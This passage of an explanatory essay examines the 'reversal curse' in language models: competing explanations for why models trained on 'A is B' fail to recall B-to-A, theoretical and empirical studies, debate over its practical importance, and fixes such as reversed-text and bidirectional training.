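Allen-Zhu and Li's main models were much smaller than the ones Max H had in mind, and the evidence on larger models consists of estimates. But the two methods have different weaknesses and their results agree, so it is very unlikely that fine-tuning alone causes the effect.

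### Should it have been a surprise?

One author said in the LessWrong thread that many of the AI researchers they had told about the result before publication were surprised. A reader said they would have predicted the opposite result because they expected a model to store the link between Tom Cruise and his mother as an abstract association that it could express in many ways.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, wrote in his newsletter that the result was shocking but, given the history, unsurprising. He traced the problem to a 1988 paper in which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who can understand *a* in relation to *b* should also be able to understand *b* in relation to *a*. Marcus's own explanation, which goes back to his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, is that neural networks can't reliably extend a relationship beyond their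 training examples because they lack explicit variables, the placeholders that let a rule apply to any case.

This explanation predicts failures that did not occur. GPT-3 had never seen the invented celebrities, yet it reversed facts about them almost perfectly when those facts were in the prompt. Marcus acknowledged that models succeed in this case but attributed their success to matching a template. But a general inability to apply a relationship to new names would not produce such a sharp difference between facts in the prompt and facts learned in training.

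Andrej Karpathy, then a researcher at OpenAI, focused on that difference. The Decoder reported that he spoke of "patchy LLM knowledge" and called the reversal curse a special case of a "weird partial generalization". His description fits the results well but doesn't explain them.

Other readers thought the result was unsurprising. One commenter on the post by Berglund and colleagues drew on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model, to argue that a model stores a fact as something like a look-up table entry, with A as input and B as output. Getting from B to A would need a separate entry, and the commenter could not see a reasonable way for a network to make the link symmetrical. Another reader suggested storing A as the vector −B, so that "is" would mean multiplying by −1, but pointed out that this fails when one thing has three names. If A = −B and B = −C,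 then A = C, when it should equal −C.

The blog post *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?* also distinguished look-up from reasoning. It argued that a prompt mentioning Tom Cruise brings up many facts about him because those facts were useful for predicting the training text. Mary Lee Pfeiffer's name is rare, so using capacity to store facts under it would do little to improve a model's predictions. The post described a similar weakness in people, who can often picture a face on hearing a name but struggle to find the name for a face.

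The point about rare names may help explain GPT-4's failure with Pfeiffer, but not the results for invented people. The comparison between models and people is also inexact. Berglund and colleagues cited psychological research showing that people find it harder to recall sequences backwards, but they knew of no human effect as stark as the one they found in models.

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, provided better evidence for the look-up view. They fine-tuned six chat models on the original invented celebrities, leaving out the Both subset, and asked both open questions and multiple-choice questions with four options. The results for Llama-2-13B-chat were typical:

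| Order in training | What the model had to give | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | Description | 95.6% | 66.8% |
| Name first | Name | 2.2% | 70.3% |
| Description first | Description | 5.7% | 25.5% |
| Description first | Name | 91.0% | 27.8% |

The open-question scores measure how many of the correct answer's words appeared in the response, so a wrong answer can earn a few points. The scores show the reversal curse in both directions. Lin and colleagues trained on every word of each sentence, which is further reason to doubt that the training data's format caused the original result.

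Multiple choice helped only when the training text gave the name before the description. When the description came first, the model could name Uriah Hawthorne if asked who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, but it did little better than the 25% expected from guessing when it had to pick the name from a list.

Lin and colleagues found a likely reason by asking models to write down a relevant fact before choosing. The models usually started from one of the names. This lets them answer a question about someone like Barrington, because they can recall the description for each name in the list, but it turns an easy question about Hawthorne into a reversed one. In one response, the model confidently attributed *Abyssal Melodies* to another person in the list and chose that person instead of Hawthorne.

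Ordinary recall from name to description would be enough to produce the models' success with name-first facts, just as it was enough when Max H had GPT-4 list celebrities and their mothers. The researchers took this success as evidence that models understand that A and B are equivalent, but the results better fit their other conclusion, that the models have trouble with backward recall.

### Why would training work in only one direction?

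Berglund and colleagues only briefly sketched an explanation. When a model trains on "A is B", the update may add information about B to the model's internal representation of A. Because the update rewards only the prediction of B from A, it need not add information about A to the representation of B, though that would also make sense.

Grosse and colleagues suggested that models might fail to reverse a fact because they process a name in different layers when reading it than when producing it. In a model's stack of layers, the lower ones begin to represent the words it has received, and the upper ones work out the details of the next word. In "George Washington was the first President", the lower layers handle Washington's name as input. To answer "Who was the first President?", the upper layers would have to produce that name. The layers don't share weights, so a change to one set doesn't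 directly change the other.

Berglund and colleagues also cited earlier research on model editing, in which researchers change a stored fact by altering a model's weights directly. One such method changed a fact in one direction without changing it in the other.

In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) proved that the curse occurs in a greatly simplified model. The model has one layer, gives equal attention to the person and the relation in a question, and represents "husband" and "wife" as exact opposites. Many settings of the weights fit the same training facts, but gradient descent, the usual training method, tends towards one with a small nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size and complexity. As a result, if this model trains only on facts such as "Alice's husband is Bob" and is then asked for Bob's wife,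 it gives Alice exactly the same score as every other candidate, which matches the original definition of the curse.

They also proved that a seemingly empty addition removes it. This "identity bridge" consists of statements linking each person to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". A two-by-two grid gives the idea. Let the rows stand for the person in the question, the columns for the person in the answer, and *x* for the unlearned link from Bob to Alice:

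| | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 1 | 1 |
| **Bob** | *x* | 1 |

The nuclear norm of this grid is √5, or about 2.24, if *x* is 0, and 2 if *x* is 1. Filling in the missing link makes the grid simpler because both rows become the same. Without the identity statements, the two diagonal entries don't have to be 1. The simplest grid then has a single 1, for Alice to Bob, and *x* stays at 0.

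In practice the method worked only partly. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on 100 randomly matched couples. The model answered about half of the reversed questions correctly, compared with almost none without the bridge. The statement "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't help, so they used "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" and repeated each forward fact six times. Accuracy was nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers but 10% for names three tokens long.

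No sentence in that training data put Bob before Alice, so the result is the kind of counterexample that Berglund and colleagues had looked for and not found. It also contradicts Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion that generative models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". Reversal is possible with left-to-right training, but the conditions that produced it are so specific that ordinary text is unlikely to meet them.

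### Does it matter in practice?

The most sustained criticism in the LessWrong thread came from a commenter who questioned whether the finding matters. The commenter argued that if a model falls short of an ideal but still does its job well, the ideal may be wrong. Systems built on formal logic respect symmetry, yet they have been far less useful than language models. The commenter also argued that a model can memorize the answer to a question people often ask, because both will appear in the training text, and that failing to answer a question nobody asks matters little.

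The commenter doubted that reversed questions, even if each is rare, are common enough as a group to limit a model's performance. They said they would be surprised if fixing the problem led to large gains on any benchmark that did not specifically test reversal.

One of the authors agreed that facts people care about tend to appear in both orders, and that tests written by people mostly cover such facts. But the author argued that this would not hold for original scientific research, where an important fact may appear only a few times because it is new, underrated or misunderstood. This is a reasonable answer to the dilemma, because a question can be important before many people have asked it, but the author gave no example of a model failing in this way.

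Another reader encountered what looked like an everyday case of the reversal curse when ChatGPT told them that the physicist Ed Witten had never won a Fields Medal, but included him when asked who won the medal in 1990. Nobody can be sure that word order was the cause without access to the training data.

Golovneva and colleagues found that models trained on text both forwards and backwards did better on standard benchmarks than models trained on the same text only forwards. But the first group also received twice as much training, so the gain may have little to do with reversal. The result therefore does little to resolve the critic's doubt about large benchmark gains.

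People also disagreed about whether the authors should have published the finding. A reader of the post by Berglund and colleagues worried that it could improve AI capabilities much more than safety. One author replied that understanding how models differ from people was worth the risk. The author argued that the risk was small because the curse could not be a serious obstacle if nobody had noticed it before, many facts appear in both orders anyway, and developers who wanted to avoid it could already have switched to bidirectional models. The paper credits Balesni and Evans with contributing to an information hazard review, which considers whether publishing a finding could cause harm.

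The authors' two defences are in some tension, because the less the curse limits current models, the safer it is to publish but the less there is to gain from fixing it. Another commenter gave a reason to study the curse that avoids this problem. A safety method might work only because a model stores the same fact separately for different contexts. The method could stop working if later models stored facts in a more unified way, so it helps to know which kind of storage the method depends on.

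### Is it easy to fix?

The critic who doubted that the curse mattered also thought developers could easily remove it by reversing half of the training text or by training a model to predict earlier words as well as later ones. One of the authors agreed that this would probably work, but only by supplying the missing order, not by getting a model to infer it. The interpretability commenter likewise said this would sidestep the problem.

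The critic replied that nobody knows how people learn, and that human brains may do something similar. The author guessed that people also learn in one direction, but rehearse what they want to remember. Someone learning Spanish might repeat "casa, house, casa, house", which contains both orders. If so, training a model on reversed text would not be cheating by human standards.

The prediction about reversed text was right. Golovneva and colleagues trained models on Allen-Zhu and Li's invented biographies, then asked them for a person's full name given all six facts. Accuracy was 0% with normal text alone and 99.0% when they added reversed text that kept names intact.

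The detailed results support the authors' reply. When the researchers reversed the order of all the words, including those within names, accuracy on full names stayed at 0%, but the models gave the right last name 99.3% of the time. In fully reversed text the last name comes first, so the models had learned to produce the part of the name that directly followed the facts. None of the methods let a model identify someone from a birth date alone. The researchers proposed that a name at the end of a reversed biography becomes tied to all the preceding facts together, not to each one separately.

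People disagreed more about bidirectional models. A commenter following up on the LessWrong discussion listed papers from 2023 and 2024 and concluded that these models suffer much less from the curse. Allen-Zhu and Li had argued that a model like BERT would not help, because it does poorly even on questions in the original order. When BERT has to fill in part of "Meta Platforms", for example, it can use the rest of the name without learning who worked there.

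Julian Coda-Forno, Jane Wang and Arslan Chaudhry tested this on the original celebrities in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. After fine-tuning, a pretrained BERT model answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly, while a standard autoregressive model scored close to zero. The setup was easier than Allen-Zhu and Li's, since BERT had been pretrained on ordinary text and only had to fill in a blank. Still, the result shows that Allen-Zhu and Li's conclusion about such models was too broad.

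The same team also trained an autoregressive model, Google's Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters, to answer 45.0% of the reversed questions. They gave it a copy of each sentence with some words blanked out, followed by the complete sentence, and trained it to predict the complete one. When Barrington's name was blanked out, the model received her description before it had to predict her name. When the researchers never blanked out the names, accuracy fell to 0% for both Gemma and BERT. Both methods therefore depended on training the model to predict the name from the description.

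The researchers then looked for signs that a successful model stores each fact once, in a form it can use in either direction. They compared the model's internal activity when answering a question and when answering its reverse, and found that the two patterns were far apart. They also trained a simple classifier to tell whether two patterns belonged to the same fact in opposite directions or to two different facts. The classifier could not distinguish a reversed fact from an unrelated one for Gemma, and for BERT it mostly confused reversed facts with other facts about the same person.

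This suggests that the fixes teach a model a second, separate entry for each fact, as the look-up view predicts. However, the classifier could detect only linear relationships, so it may have missed a nonlinear connection between the two directions.
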